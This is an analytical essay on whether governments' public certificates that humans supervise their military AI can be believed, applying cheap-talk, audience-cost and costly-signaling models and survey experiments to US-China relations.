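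The state's promise of restraint is self-committing. If the rival believes it and holds back too, the state gets 9 by keeping its word and 8 by breaking it. But the promise is not self-signaling, because a state that has already decided to automate still prefers a restrained rival. It gets 8 if the rival holds back and 7 if the rival automates.

If the payoff for automating while the rival holds back falls from 8 to 6 for both sides, a state that means to automate would rather have its rival automate too, because it gets 7 instead of 6. It has no reason to promise restraint, so only states that intend restraint will promise it, and their rivals can believe them. The change also lowers how sure a state must be of its rival's restraint before it should hold back, from 87.5 percent to 70 percent.

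It is hard to think of military situations that fit the 6, because an automated state would have to do worse against a rival that kept people in control than against one that had automated. An automated battery that destroys a drone causes a smaller crisis than one that kills a pilot, so its owner might prefer the rival to send drones. But if the main benefit of automation is speed, an automated state does better against a slower opponent, and the 8 is more realistic. Even the 8 may be too low. If automating against a restrained rival were worth more than 9, the promise would not be self-committing either. The game would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by automating whatever the other does, and Farrell and Rabin see no way for purely self-interested players to escape one by talking.

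They still doubt Aumann's objection, and they have some evidence. An invitation to a competitor to fix prices is not self-signaling either, because a firm that plans to undercut its competitor would still like it to charge more. Yet antitrust law treats such talk as dangerous, and experiments generally support that view. They also cite a bargaining experiment in which people who could talk did better than the theoretical maximum for self-interested players. They take this as a sign that some people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them. It is hard to know how far these results apply to defense ministries, which have more at stake than experimental subjects and employ people to deceive the other side.

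### Accidents and forgone advantages

Whether to believe a certificate therefore depends on the payoffs, which differ between two claims that governments tend to treat as one: that a state's systems will not start a war by accident, and that the state is giving up a military advantage.

No government gains from an accidental war, so each has a reason to install safeguards whatever its rival does. A promise to install them is therefore self-committing, meaning that a government that expects to be believed has a reason to keep it. A claim to have them already is self-signaling if the government would want it believed only when it is true, and that depends on what the rival would do if it learned that the safeguards were weak. If the rival would keep its aircraft at a distance and wait before answering a stray missile, a government with weak safeguards would want the rival to know. But if the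 rival would put its forces on alert or plan to strike first in a crisis, the same government would have a reason to hide the weakness, even though both sides fear accidents.

A promise to forgo an advantage is harder to believe. A government that pledges its drone swarms will wait for a person to choose each target gives up speed if it keeps its word, and it wants its rival to do the same whether or not it does. At best, these are the payoffs Aumann described. The pledge that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in Lima in 2024, to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, is mainly about preventing accidents. The Shenzhen agreement on military decisions in general covers both accident prevention and promises to forgo an advantage.

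Whether rivals share an interest in a safeguard can depend on the circumstances. A rule that an officer must approve each shot barely hinders an air-defense battery on a quiet border and may prevent a disaster, but in a war it may use up the few seconds the battery needs to survive. A rival therefore has better reason to believe that the rule applies in peacetime than that it would remain in force through the first day of fighting. A certificate that does not distinguish the two cases is only as credible as its claim about wartime.

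### Statements that make a rival prepare

In the fall of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied privately that it could not guarantee its neutrality. It moved no troops and did not stake its public reputation on the answer, but from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria-Hungary. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, explains why Russia believed a statement that had no direct cost. Both governments knew that even a veiled threat might push Russia into an alliance with France. Germany took that risk anyway, so it probably meant what it said.

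In Fearon's model, a threatened state can only give way or fight. Trager's model also lets it prepare by arming, finding allies or mobilizing troops. Once prepared, it may attack even if the other side was bluffing. This makes bluffing dangerous, so some states that would not fight don't make threats. If preparations make no difference to a war, this deterrent disappears and threats have no influence.

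In Trager's worked example, a threat informs the target even though it is costless and unverifiable. The target initially estimates a 14 percent chance that the other state would go to war over the issue. A threat raises this estimate to 31 percent, and the absence of a threat lowers it to zero. In the notation used for certificates, all the states that would fight make the threat (*r* = 1), as do about 37 percent of the others (*q* ≈ 0.37), by a rough calculation from his figures.

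A rival that believes a threat prepares for it, which hurts a bluffer and so discourages false threats. But a certificate is an assurance, and a rival that believes it relaxes, which helps a liar and so encourages false certificates.

The closest thing to an assurance in Trager's model is a state's decision not to threaten. How much the target can infer from that silence depends on how much the state would gain from a surprise attack. If the target will probably give way when threatened, states that are willing to fight say so, and silence is very reassuring. In one version of the example, it lowers the target's estimate of the chance that the state is willing to fight from 14 percent to zero. If the target would probably use the warning to prepare, the most determined states attack without warning, and silence lowers the estimate only from 14 percent to 13. Trager illustrates this with Israel's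 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor. A threat beforehand would most likely have led Iraq to mobilize its air defenses rather than stop building the reactor.

Autonomous weapons that react faster than people seem to make surprise more valuable, which puts certificates nearer the 13 percent case. The model gives more reason to believe alarming statements. If a government announces that its batteries will fire on any aircraft that crosses a certain line, without waiting for an officer's approval, it invites its rival to build countermeasures and find allies. A government that was bluffing would have less reason to accept those consequences, so the rival should take the announcement fairly seriously.

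### Talking before arming

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) offers a more hopeful account of reassurance. It models two governments that each decide whether to acquire new weapons. Nearly every kind of government would prefer that neither did, but would arm if it expected the other to. A few kinds would arm regardless.

Those few can start an arms race. Suppose they make up 1 percent of governments. Any government that would arm at a 1 percent risk of facing an armed rival then arms too. If this brings the total to 3 percent, governments that would arm at a 3 percent risk join in, and so on. Baliga and Sjöström find conditions under which this continues until every government has armed, although almost none wanted to.

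They then let each government send a dovish or a hawkish message before it decides whether to arm. Governments differ in how much they want to know what the other side will do, so these messages can be informative despite Aumann's objection that every government wants its rival unarmed and should send whichever message best achieves that. Baliga and Sjöström describe three types. The normal type arms only if it is almost certain that its rival will. The very tough type always arms. The fairly tough type wants to do whatever its rival does, so a wrong guess hurts it most. It sends the hawkish message, which makes the rival more likely to arm but removes the doubt about what the rival will do. The other two types send the dovish message. If governments that always arm are rare enough, talk cuts the probability of an arms race from one to nearly zero.

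A rival that reads certificates this way has to accept that a dovish message slightly raises the chance that the sender is very tough. Normal and very tough governments both send the message, and fairly tough ones do not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 of 100 governments are normal, 8 are fairly tough and 2 are very tough. After a dovish message, the chance that the sender is normal rises from 90 percent to about 98 percent, and the chance that it is very tough rises from 2 percent to about 2.2 percent.

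Baliga and Sjöström read Hitler's diplomacy as an insincere version of the dovish strategy. In the 1935 naval accord, Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35 percent of the size of Britain's, and Britain decided that trusting Hitler was worth the risk. Baliga and Sjöström's explanation of why talk works requires leaders like him to be rare. An American official who thinks Beijing will automate no matter what Washington does, or a Chinese official who thinks the same of Washington, would reject that assumption.

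Talk also fails in the model if the game is a prisoner's dilemma, which Baliga and Sjöström consider more likely when the side that strikes first gains a large advantage. They add that cheap talk cannot be the solution if the problem is an imperfect warning system. Two governments may convince each other that neither wants a war and still have one by accident because a sensor registered a flock of birds as missiles. A certificate could help if it conveyed how reliable the warning system was rather than how peaceful the government was, but the government would first have to know how reliable the system was.

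### Keeping a rival in doubt

Some governments would rather not reassure their rivals. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) consider a small country that may have acquired advanced weapons and a big power that may attack it. The big power can be a hawk, which always attacks, a dove, which never does, or an opportunist, which attacks only if it thinks the small country is unarmed.

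If inspections always revealed the truth, the small country would have a strong incentive to arm, because opportunists would attack it if it didn't. If it can leave them unsure whether it is armed, their doubt protects it, and it may not buy the weapons. When weapons are expensive enough, ambiguity reduces arming so much that every kind of big power is better off without inspections. Saddam Hussein seems to have relied on such doubt. After he told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, he rejected a suggestion to make this clear publicly, because he thought it would encourage his enemies to attack.

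Careful oversight of military AI could create a similar problem. If a rival knew that a battery always waited for an officer, it might try to overwhelm the battery before the officer could respond. A state with good oversight may therefore prefer to leave the rival unsure. This would lower *r*, and with it the value of a certificate.

Costless messages convey information in this model, but only those from the big power. A big power that is an opportunist may send a tough message, which amounts to a demand for inspections, while a hawk or a dove sends a conciliatory one to discourage the small country from arming. This can happen only if the big power is not much more likely to be a hawk than a dove. The small country, which is in the position of a certifying state, sends no message about its intentions. Baliga and Sjöström leave that option out because a dangerous government would never admit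 that it is dangerous.

The model fits the United States and China badly in other ways. Both are heavily armed, so neither is in the small country's position, and each has secrets to keep from the other. Baliga and Sjöström also assume that inspectors are cheap and never make mistakes. Without inspectors who could establish how a rival supervises its AI, a tough message could not lead to an informative inspection, and the rival could keep others uncertain about its supervision.

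## The case that reputation and audience costs keep certifiers honest

A government that would benefit from its rival's misplaced trust might still certify honestly if it expected to be punished for lying. Research on this possibility began with threats. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a war of attrition in which two leaders decide at each moment whether to attack, escalate or back down. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, a penalty at home or abroad for retreating from a public stand, and this cost grows as the confrontation continues. Continuing is therefore riskier for a leader who doesn't mean to fight, so each side can learn something from how long the other keeps going.

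Snyder and Borghard (2011) explain in *The Cost of Empty Threats* that Fearon separated the audience cost from the loss of the dispute itself. A leader who backs down loses whatever was at stake, with or without earlier threats. The audience cost is only the extra penalty for having taken a stand first.

The same distinction applies to certificates. If an unsupervised drone boat sinks a fishing vessel, the government that owns it will face an outcry whether or not it had publicly certified that an officer approved every shot. Fear of that outcry is a reason to supervise drone boats, but it discourages false certificates only if being lied to would make people angrier.

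### When a penalty deters a false certificate

A rival can test a threat by defying it, and everyone then sees whether the leader carries it out. But a certificate describes what happens inside command posts, and could stay false for years without anyone outside noticing. A government considering a lie will therefore multiply the penalty by the chance that someone finds out.

Let *V* be what a non-complying state gains if its rival believes the certificate, *e* the probability that the lie comes out, and *c* the penalty if it does. Silence is worth 0 and lying is worth *V* − *e* × *c* on average, so the state certifies falsely only if

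*V* > *e* × *c*

With *V* = 10 and *c* = 40, the state does better to stay silent if the chance of exposure is above 25 percent. If *c* is only 20, the threshold is 50 percent. If *c* is below 10, even certain exposure doesn't deter the lie. This assumes the state keeps its gains after exposure, as it might if the rival had already canceled a weapons program. If exposure wipes out the gains too, the threshold at *c* = 40 falls to 20 percent.

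*V* also depends on how many other states lie, because rivals trust certificates less when many are false. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 states comply. Suppose all 40 certify, and the gain from certifying is 10 times the probability a rival assigns to a certifying state being compliant. Non-complying states will then keep certifying until the gain falls to the expected penalty. With *c* = 40, the results are as follows.

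| Chance of exposure | Share of non-complying states that certify | Belief after a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent or less | all | 0.40 |
| 15 percent | 44 percent | 0.60 |
| 20 percent | 17 percent | 0.80 |
| 25 percent or more | none | 1 |

A penalty too weak to stop every lie can therefore still make certificates fairly informative. Sceptics need to show that the expected penalty is so small that nearly all non-complying governments would lie, not just some of them. The numbers here are invented, though, and nobody seems to have measured *V* or *c* for military AI.

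The calculation also assumes that the government knows it is lying. If the official who signs thinks the certificate has an even chance of being true, her expected penalty halves, and the threshold at *c* = 40 rises from 25 to 50 percent.

Signaling theorists call this kind of penalty "tying hands", and *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) lists it as one of four types of cost. It appeals to a certifying state because an honest government incurs no penalty.

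### What voters punish

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence that voters penalize leaders who make empty threats. Tomz asked Americans about a president who kept troops at home after a foreign country invaded its neighbor. In one version, the president had said the United States would stay out. In another, he had threatened to intervene. Approval was 16 points lower after the empty threat. The penalty grew with the level of escalation and was especially clear among politically active citizens.

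Levy, McKoy and colleagues, in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), added a case closer to a certificate, in which the president promises restraint and then breaks the promise. They divided 2,226 Americans into six groups and compared each president who broke his word with a consistent one whose choice led to the same outcome.

| What the president did | Approval | Approval of the consistent president | Difference in points |
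|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened force, then stayed out | 29% | 51% | −22 |
| Promised to stay out, then sent troops | 41% | 53% | −12 |
| Threatened force, then stayed out, citing new information | 65% | 51% | +14 |
| Promised to stay out, then sent troops, citing new information | 51% | 53% | −2 |

Voters punished the broken promise about half as much as the empty threat, and a good excuse more or less removed the penalty. The excuse was strong, since respondents read that new information had shown intervention to be in the national interest and that military experts agreed. A government that loosened its oversight a year after certifying could plausibly offer a similar excuse, such as that the enemy had fielded faster drones. That excuse would be much less convincing if the certificate had been false when the government issued it.

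The 12-point penalty may not be robust. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in the summer of 2021, in which Americans punished the empty threat again but did not punish the broken promise to stay out. Both surveys concerned a promise to keep American troops out of a war, a promise many voters would want kept for their own reasons. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that Americans would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit.

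Voters in these experiments may also be punishing more than inconsistency. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, argue that a president who makes an empty threat loses support partly for being inconsistent and partly for threatening force in the first place, which they call a belligerence cost. A certificate threatens nobody, so only the penalty for inconsistency would carry over, and the 22 points probably overstate it. The 12 points may understate it, because the consistent president in that comparison had also threatened force, and any dislike of the threat would have lowered his approval and narrowed the gap.

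Researchers also dispute whether voters care about the country's reputation at all. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) questions whether the earlier experiments show that they do. If voters mainly punish leaders who look incompetent, a president who deceived a rival might have little to fear from them. But Levy and colleagues found that worry about whether other countries would believe future American promises explained more of the penalty than judgments of competence did.

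Party loyalty doesn't seem to protect a leader much from audience costs, at least in surveys. In an experiment during the 2016 presidential transition, *Is There a Trump Effect?* found that Republicans and Democrats imposed equal costs on Donald Trump for making an empty threat.

### The shortage of historical cases

Leaders who have suffered audience costs in real crises are much harder to find. Snyder and Borghard looked at crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any evidence of them. The historian Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen great-power crises and found none, according to the encyclopedia entry *Audience cost*.

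Defenders of the theory reply that leaders avoid bluffs they expect to be punished for. If so, the penalty can deter bluffing without ever being imposed, and the historical record would look much the same as if no penalty existed. Snyder and Borghard accept that leaders avoid reckless bluffs, but think the main reason is that empty threats are bad policy. Similarly, if no government had ever been punished for a false certificate, that could mean governments were honest, nobody had caught the dishonest ones, or nobody cared.

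Snyder and Borghard also found that the public cares more about what a policy achieves than whether it matches what the leader said earlier. They found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. By the same reasoning, a hawkish public would probably forgive a government that had quietly removed officers from the firing decision, provided the weapons worked.

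Their most useful point for certificates is that leaders rarely word threats clearly enough for anyone to catch them in a bluff. Leaders warn of "grave consequences" without saying what these are, when they will follow or what would trigger them. If they later want to back down, they can argue that the other side's action wasn't the kind they had warned against.

The Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves similar room. If an operator had four seconds to consider each target, the government could still insist that this was appropriate. It would have more trouble defending those four seconds if it had certified that an officer studies every target for at least a minute. Critics can check a precise certificate against leaked records or an accident report, so both *e* and *c* are likely to be higher.

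In Crawford and Sobel's model, lying carries no penalty and exact claims aren't credible. But if a government would be penalized for lying, detail makes its certificate more believable, and a government that insists on vague wording may be limiting the penalty it could later face.

### Audiences in autocracies

Fearon expected audience costs to be larger where leaders answer to domestic audiences, above all in democracies. This would make a Chinese certificate less credible than an identical American one. Jessica Weeks challenged Fearon's claim in 2008, arguing that an autocrat also faces audience costs if members of the elite have the incentive and ability to coordinate against him, and if foreigners can see that they might. Her statistical analysis of militarized disputes supported the view that democracies are no better than most autocracies at generating audience costs.

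Foreigners do at least seem to recognize that leaders face audience costs. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* reports a survey experiment with 1,404 Americans, who correctly perceived that a leader threatening their country would lose support at home by backing down. This only partly answers Snyder and Borghard's objection that authoritarian leaders misread democratic politics, because a survey of Americans can't show how the Politburo judges the pressures on an American president.

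Weeks's argument works less well for certificates than for threats. Senior Chinese officials might turn on a leader who made threats over Taiwan and then backed down, because the retreat would humiliate the country. They would have less obvious reason to turn on one who had misled Washington about who supervises a drone swarm, and Washington might not hear of it if they did.

Jessica Chen Weiss's work on China points to another audience, the nationalist public. When Beijing lets people voice hawkish opinions, backing down becomes politically riskier, so foreign governments have more reason to take its threats seriously. But those people want toughness, so they would be more likely to punish a leader for restricting the army than for only pretending to do so. Both accounts therefore better explain why a rival might believe a Chinese threat than why it might believe a Chinese assurance.

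Much the same may be true of American voters. In both countries, domestic audiences provide less reason to trust certificates than the research on threats suggests, and the difference between democracies and autocracies may also be smaller for certificates than for threats.

### Reputation abroad

Foreign governments can punish a lie by not believing the next statement. *The Might of the Pen* (Sartori 2002) models diplomacy as cheap talk in a game that states play repeatedly as circumstances change. A state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate and is less likely to get what it wants in the near future. It may therefore pass up a useful bluff today so that others will believe it when more is at stake.

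Guisinger and Smith (2002), in *Honest Threats*, reach a similar conclusion. In their model, others believe a country or leader only as long as its record is clean, so leaders keep their word to be believed in later crises. Citizens also have a reason to punish a leader who lies, because he has lost credibility the country will need. Reputation abroad and punishment at home are therefore partly the same mechanism.

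The size of the penalty depends on how long others remember the lie. Suppose credibility is worth 4 units a year to a government, and it values each year 10 percent less than the one before. If its rival would never believe it again after a lie, the government would lose about 36 units in total, counting from next year. With *V* = 10, a chance of exposure above 28 percent is then enough to deter a false certificate. If the rival forgives after three years, the loss is only about 9.8 units, and the government would lie even if exposure were certain.

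The argument therefore fails if governments soon forget a lie, or if a leader cares only about the two years left in office. It also requires the certifying government to have some credibility to lose. A rival that already treats everything Beijing or Washington says about its weapons as propaganda can't punish a lie by believing less. The penalty would then have to come from governments that are still undecided.

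### Experiments on assurances

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, tested whether a good record makes an assurance more believable. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to advise on an imaginary crisis set in 2025. China demands that the United States recognize its claim to the Senkaku/Diaoyu Islands. It threatens "active measures" if Washington refuses, but also says it looks forward to peaceful relations. Half the respondents read that China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam to divide another group of islands. The rest read that China had pressed Vietnam for more after making the agreement. The experiment also varied which side had military superiority in the region.

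Respondents then judged whether China would leave American forces in the region alone if Washington conceded the islands. On a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means the most confidence in China's restraint, the average was 1.72 when China had pressed Vietnam and 2.06 when it had kept the deal. A good record raised confidence from slightly below the middle of the scale to slightly above it. It also made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist the demand, but made no measurable difference to whether they believed China's threat.

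Chinese military superiority had the opposite effect, lowering confidence in the assurance by about 0.2 points. Certificates from a state with a large lead in military AI might similarly reassure rivals less, because that state could take more advantage of misplaced trust.

The experiment can't fully separate the effect of broken promises from that of aggression, because when China broke its word to Vietnam, it had also bullied Vietnam. A survey experiment by the political scientist Takei, which Patell and Guest cite in support of audience costs, separates the two by varying whether respondents learn of a broken commitment while keeping the military buildup the same. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military buildup at some point in the 2030s. Some also read that the buildup departed from the country's earlier commitment, which was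 to peaceful development in China's case and to military restraint in Japan's.

Takei then asked the American respondents how likely they were to believe the country's future commitments, on a scale from 1 to 4. Learning of the broken commitment lowered the score by 0.40 points for China but only 0.16 for Japan, a US ally. The share who said they would probably believe China fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan it fell by 5, which was not statistically significant.

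The penalty was also fairly narrow. Respondents who learned of the breach were not clearly less willing to work with either government, and most of Takei's other measures of reputation showed no significant effect. A government whose false certificate was exposed might lose credibility but still get the trade deal or summit it wanted.

Both experiments show that a bad record makes people less willing to believe a state. The case for certificates also requires that a rival trust an assurance more today because it knows a lie would hurt the state that told it. Takei regards this as an open question. In Kydd and McManus's model, from *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, assurances can prevent a war, but Cebul and colleagues point out that the domestic cost of breaking them is an assumption of the model.

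A reputation for restraint also differs from a reputation for honesty. Cebul and colleagues note that a state may bluff in disputes and still keep every formal agreement. Their experiment was about restraint, whereas a false certificate mainly damages a reputation for honesty. A rival might conclude that a government had lied about its targeting software and still expect it to respect a border.

### Which penalties could attach to a certificate

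In the United States, Congress is more likely than voters to punish a false declaration. Few voters are likely to follow how the Pentagon supervises its targeting software, but Senators Gallego and Kelly have already taken up the subject. Lawmakers can hold hearings and cut budgets, and an official who knowingly misleads a congressional investigation risks prosecution. A declaration made only to foreigners carries no such risk, so requiring officials to repeat it to a congressional committee would make signing a false one more dangerous, whatever the public thought about deceiving China. China has no comparable legislature, so any punishment for its leaders would have to come from the party elite or foreign governments.

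Allies could also impose a penalty. Their troops may operate near American autonomous weapons, so they have their own reasons to care whether the certificate is true, and they could respond to a lie by sharing less data or keeping their forces apart. Takei's results suggest that allies would be more forgiving than rivals, but they also have more trust and cooperation to withdraw. China has fewer military allies, but the governments that buy its drones might react similarly.

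Penalties from abroad deter a state only to the extent that it needs other countries. Patell and Guest point out that these penalties could become negligible if AI gave one state such a lead that it no longer cared how others treated it. This is an extreme case, but a government that expects such a lead might give less weight to its future reputation well before achieving it.

A false certificate can also hurt the state that issued it, even if no one tries to punish that state. Suppose a state certifies that an officer approves every strike, and then one of its drones fires on a rival's ship by mistake and kills sailors. The state would want to tell the rival at once that no one had ordered the attack. To do so, it would have to admit that the certificate was wrong, which would damage its credibility just when it needed the rival to believe it. If it stood by the certificate instead, it would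 let the rival believe that an officer had chosen to fire, which could start a war.

This risk is greater for a government whose weapons often act without approval than for one whose officers approve each strike, so the first government has more reason to avoid the claim or to include an exception for malfunctions. A rival should therefore give somewhat more weight to a certificate without such an exception, provided that the government issuing it has considered accidents at all.

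## The case that a certification informs only alongside a costly act

Fear of punishment deters governments from certifying falsely only if they expect to be caught. A rival that doubts they do can look instead at what a state gave up when it certified. That sacrifice helps the rival tell careful states from careless ones only if careless states would refuse it more often, and such sacrifices are hard to find.

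### Four kinds of cost

*Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) credits the economist Thomas Schelling with working out in the 1950s how a state can make a commitment more believable by tying its own hands. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes this from sinking costs. A leader ties his hands by creating a penalty he will suffer only if he breaks his word. He sinks costs by spending something at the outset that he can't recover whatever he does next, as when he mobilizes troops.

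Quek noticed that this distinction combines two questions: when the state incurs the cost, and whether its later conduct changes the amount. Separating these questions gives four types of cost.

| Type of cost | When the state pays | Does later conduct change the amount? | Example for military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, only a state that breaks its word pays | A statute requiring an officer to approve each strike |
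| Sunk | Now | No | Money spent setting up a test organization |
| Installment | Later | No | Salaries for a permanent oversight staff |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, a state that keeps its word recovers some or all of it | A deposit that the state forfeits if it breaks its word |

Quek's examples are about threats. If the United States builds a nuclear base in an ally's territory to show that it will defend the ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost, because a state that goes to war recovers part of the expense through lower losses. Most real acts involve more than one type of cost. A test organization, for example, requires spending on buildings now and salaries later, and a minister who opened it with a speech would be embarrassed to close it.

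A state may stop paying installments, so a rival should discount oversight staff that a government has only promised to hire. The Pentagon's responsible AI office, for example, had filled three of its ten positions when the GAO looked.

In December 2017, Quek tested all four types of cost on 1,707 American adults. They read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each respondent learned of one type of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly", and rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The table shows the average ratings.

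| Type of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost made the threat more believable only when X could recover it. For the other types, a threat with a cost of 2 was no more believable than one with a cost of 0, which fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal suggests the sender can't bear the cost of a full one. Comparing the types with one another is risky because the wording of their descriptions must have influenced the answers: a costless threat is the same in every row, yet its rating ranges from 3.11 to 4.45. Comparing costs within each row is safer and suggests that a token sacrifice would do little to make a certificate more believable, though this is a guess because the experiment tested threats, not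 reassurances.

### The 2023 proposal for AI

In October 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Decoding Intentions*, which applied the four types to AI. The brief's examples of tying hands were policy statements, votes in international bodies and public commitments to test models. For sunk costs, it suggested licensing rules and large investments in test facilities. For installment costs, it suggested continuing verification of AI systems and accounting for the chips in data centers. Its examples of reducible costs included investment in more interpretable models, an investment a developer might recoup over time. One of its three case studies dealt with military AI and autonomy.

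CSET defined a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender suffers if it fails to keep its word. That definition fits tying hands well, but a government that builds a test range pays for it whether or not it keeps its word. The difference matters for certificates because an expense that honest and dishonest states both bear may not help rivals tell them apart. Policy statements tie a government's hands only if somebody will punish it for breaking them, and the research on audience costs gives weak grounds for expecting anyone to punish a broken assurance.

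In the brief, CSET also acknowledged that openness conflicts with security and that a signal can be costly by accident. American statements about democratic AI, for example, can alienate partners who don't share those values or invite charges of hypocrisy. CSET recommended that officials try out costly signals in tabletop exercises and in talks with allies and competitors.

CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023), an op-ed by Owen Daniels in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, discussed President Biden's executive order on AI and the need for clear signals in AI policy. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A foreign government that had taken the order as a lasting sign of American intentions would have been wrong within 15 months. No government is publicly known to have backed a certificate of its military AI with a deposit or anything similar.

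### Why a liar may outbid an honest state

Suppose that 40 of 100 states comply, and that being believed is worth 10 to a complying state and 30 to a non-complying one, which gains more if a rival lowers its guard. Suppose also that certifying has a fixed cost, such as building a new test range.

| Price of certifying | Complying states that pay | Non-complying states that pay | Belief after a certificate |
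|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | all | all | 0.40 |
| 15 | none | all | 0 |
| 35 | none | none | no state certifies |

Complying states would pay at most 10 for a certificate, while noncomplying states would pay up to 30 to certify falsely, so no price attracts only complying states. Below 10, both kinds of state buy the certificate and the rival learns nothing from it. Between 10 and 30, only noncomplying states buy it, so having one would be evidence of poor oversight.

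Sunk costs work better for threats than for reassurances. A state that means to fight for a territory gets some use out of the troops and fortifications it pays for, but a bluffer that plans to back down doesn't. Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that states find it easier to show resolve than good intentions partly because military preparations strengthen a resolved state, while military restraint weakens a peaceful one.

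The result depends on the liar valuing trust more, which is plausible but not certain. A non-complying state might expect to be exposed fairly soon. If trust is worth 5 a year, a complying state that expects to keep it for ten years values it at 50, while a liar that expects exposure after two years values it at 10. A sunk cost of 20 would then be worth bearing only for the complying state. Firms that spend heavily on advertising a new product may rely on a similar difference, because the money is wasted if customers try the product once and never come back.

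### A price that differs by kind of state

Yoder points out that a credible signal has to be costly to a dishonest sender but need not cost an honest one anything. Suppose a certifying state must keep a human approval step in its air defenses. This costs a complying state 2, because it has already trained its officers and designed its tactics around the delay. It costs a non-complying state 35, because it would have to retrain its crews and give up the speed it was counting on. The complying state gains 8 by certifying (10 − 2). The non-complying state would lose 5 (30 − 35), so it does not certify, and a certificate raises the rival's belief that the state complies to 1.

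Real differences in cost would be less clear-cut. If the cost to non-complying states ranged evenly from 10 to 50, half of them would accept it to gain 30, and the rival's belief would rise only to 0.57.

The signals that researchers have proposed for reassurance, such as cutting forces or buying only defensive weapons, are often costly for honest states too. Yoder attributes this to states usually having more than one possible enemy. If the United States slowed its air defenses to reassure China, they would also be slower against Russia or Iran. Suppose this raised the cost of the approval step for a complying state from 2 to 12. Being believed is worth only 10 to that state, so it would not certify either. Honest states would then send only weaker signals, which liars can easily copy.

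### Kydd's case for starting small

Andrew Kydd is more optimistic. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), he argues that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states are. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) set out his model with these payoffs.

| Outcome | Benign state gets | Hostile state gets |
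|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects while the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates while the other defects | −1 | −1 |

Benign and hostile states lose equally if the other side exploits them, but only hostile states do better by exploiting than by cooperating. Two states play two rounds with different stakes. In the first round, cooperating might mean keeping autonomous boats out of a disputed strait for a month. If the stakes in that round are very low, a hostile state also cooperates, so that it can exploit its rival's trust when more is at stake. If they are too high, even a benign state is afraid to cooperate. At stakes in between, only benign states cooperate, so each state learns whether the other is benign or hostile.

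The width of that middle range depends on how much the two sides already trust each other. With the payoffs in the table, if each state thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other is benign, the stakes of the opening round must be between 40 and 67 percent of those of the main round. At 10 percent, the range shrinks to between 20 and 25 percent. Kydd concluded that two benign states can always find a suitable first step, however much they distrust each other, and in the model they can. But two defense ministries would struggle to agree on the value of a month without boats to within 5 percent of the value of a treaty.

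Yoder and Haynes had people play the game in a laboratory. Benign players identified one another best at intermediate stakes, as Kydd predicted. But they cooperated less often than the model implies, and low initial trust did more damage than it predicts. Even the most credible signals left players quite unsure about their partners. Costly acts therefore seem to work as the theory describes, but more weakly.

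### Restraint by a far more powerful state

Patell and Guest apply the four types of cost to a much larger promise than a certificate. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They define powerful AI as AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. In their hardest case, the United States alone has such AI and gains a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way indefinitely in every area of power. A rival that saw this coming might start a war to prevent it. Patell and Guest think such an advantage may not be possible, but that fear of it could still cause a war.

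They argue that two problems make reassurance especially hard here. One is the "power shift" problem, which is that a signal sent today has to be informative about a state that will later be much stronger. A deposit of $100 billion is a large sum now, but it might matter little to a country that AI had made many times richer. Yoder sees a similar difficulty with any rising state, because a weak state has reason to cooperate whatever its intentions. In the early 2000s, American observers could not tell whether China cooperated because of its goals or only because it was still weak. A Chinese certificate would raise the same doubt if China were behind in military AI and expected to catch up.

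Patell and Guest's "type shift" problem is that a government's intentions can change, whether because new leaders take over or because the old ones find power tempting. In their model, a rival refrains from preventive war only if the chance that a restrained government will turn aggressive is no higher than

cost of war to the rival / cost to the rival of being dominated

If the rival would lose 20 from war and 100 from domination, the limit is 20 percent. But the limit matters only when the penalty for breaking the promise is too weak to restrain an aggressive government. According to Patell and Guest's analysis of tying hands, a penalty larger than the gains from domination would restrain new leaders as well as current ones. Penalties that bind successors are therefore more valuable than evidence about the current leaders' character.

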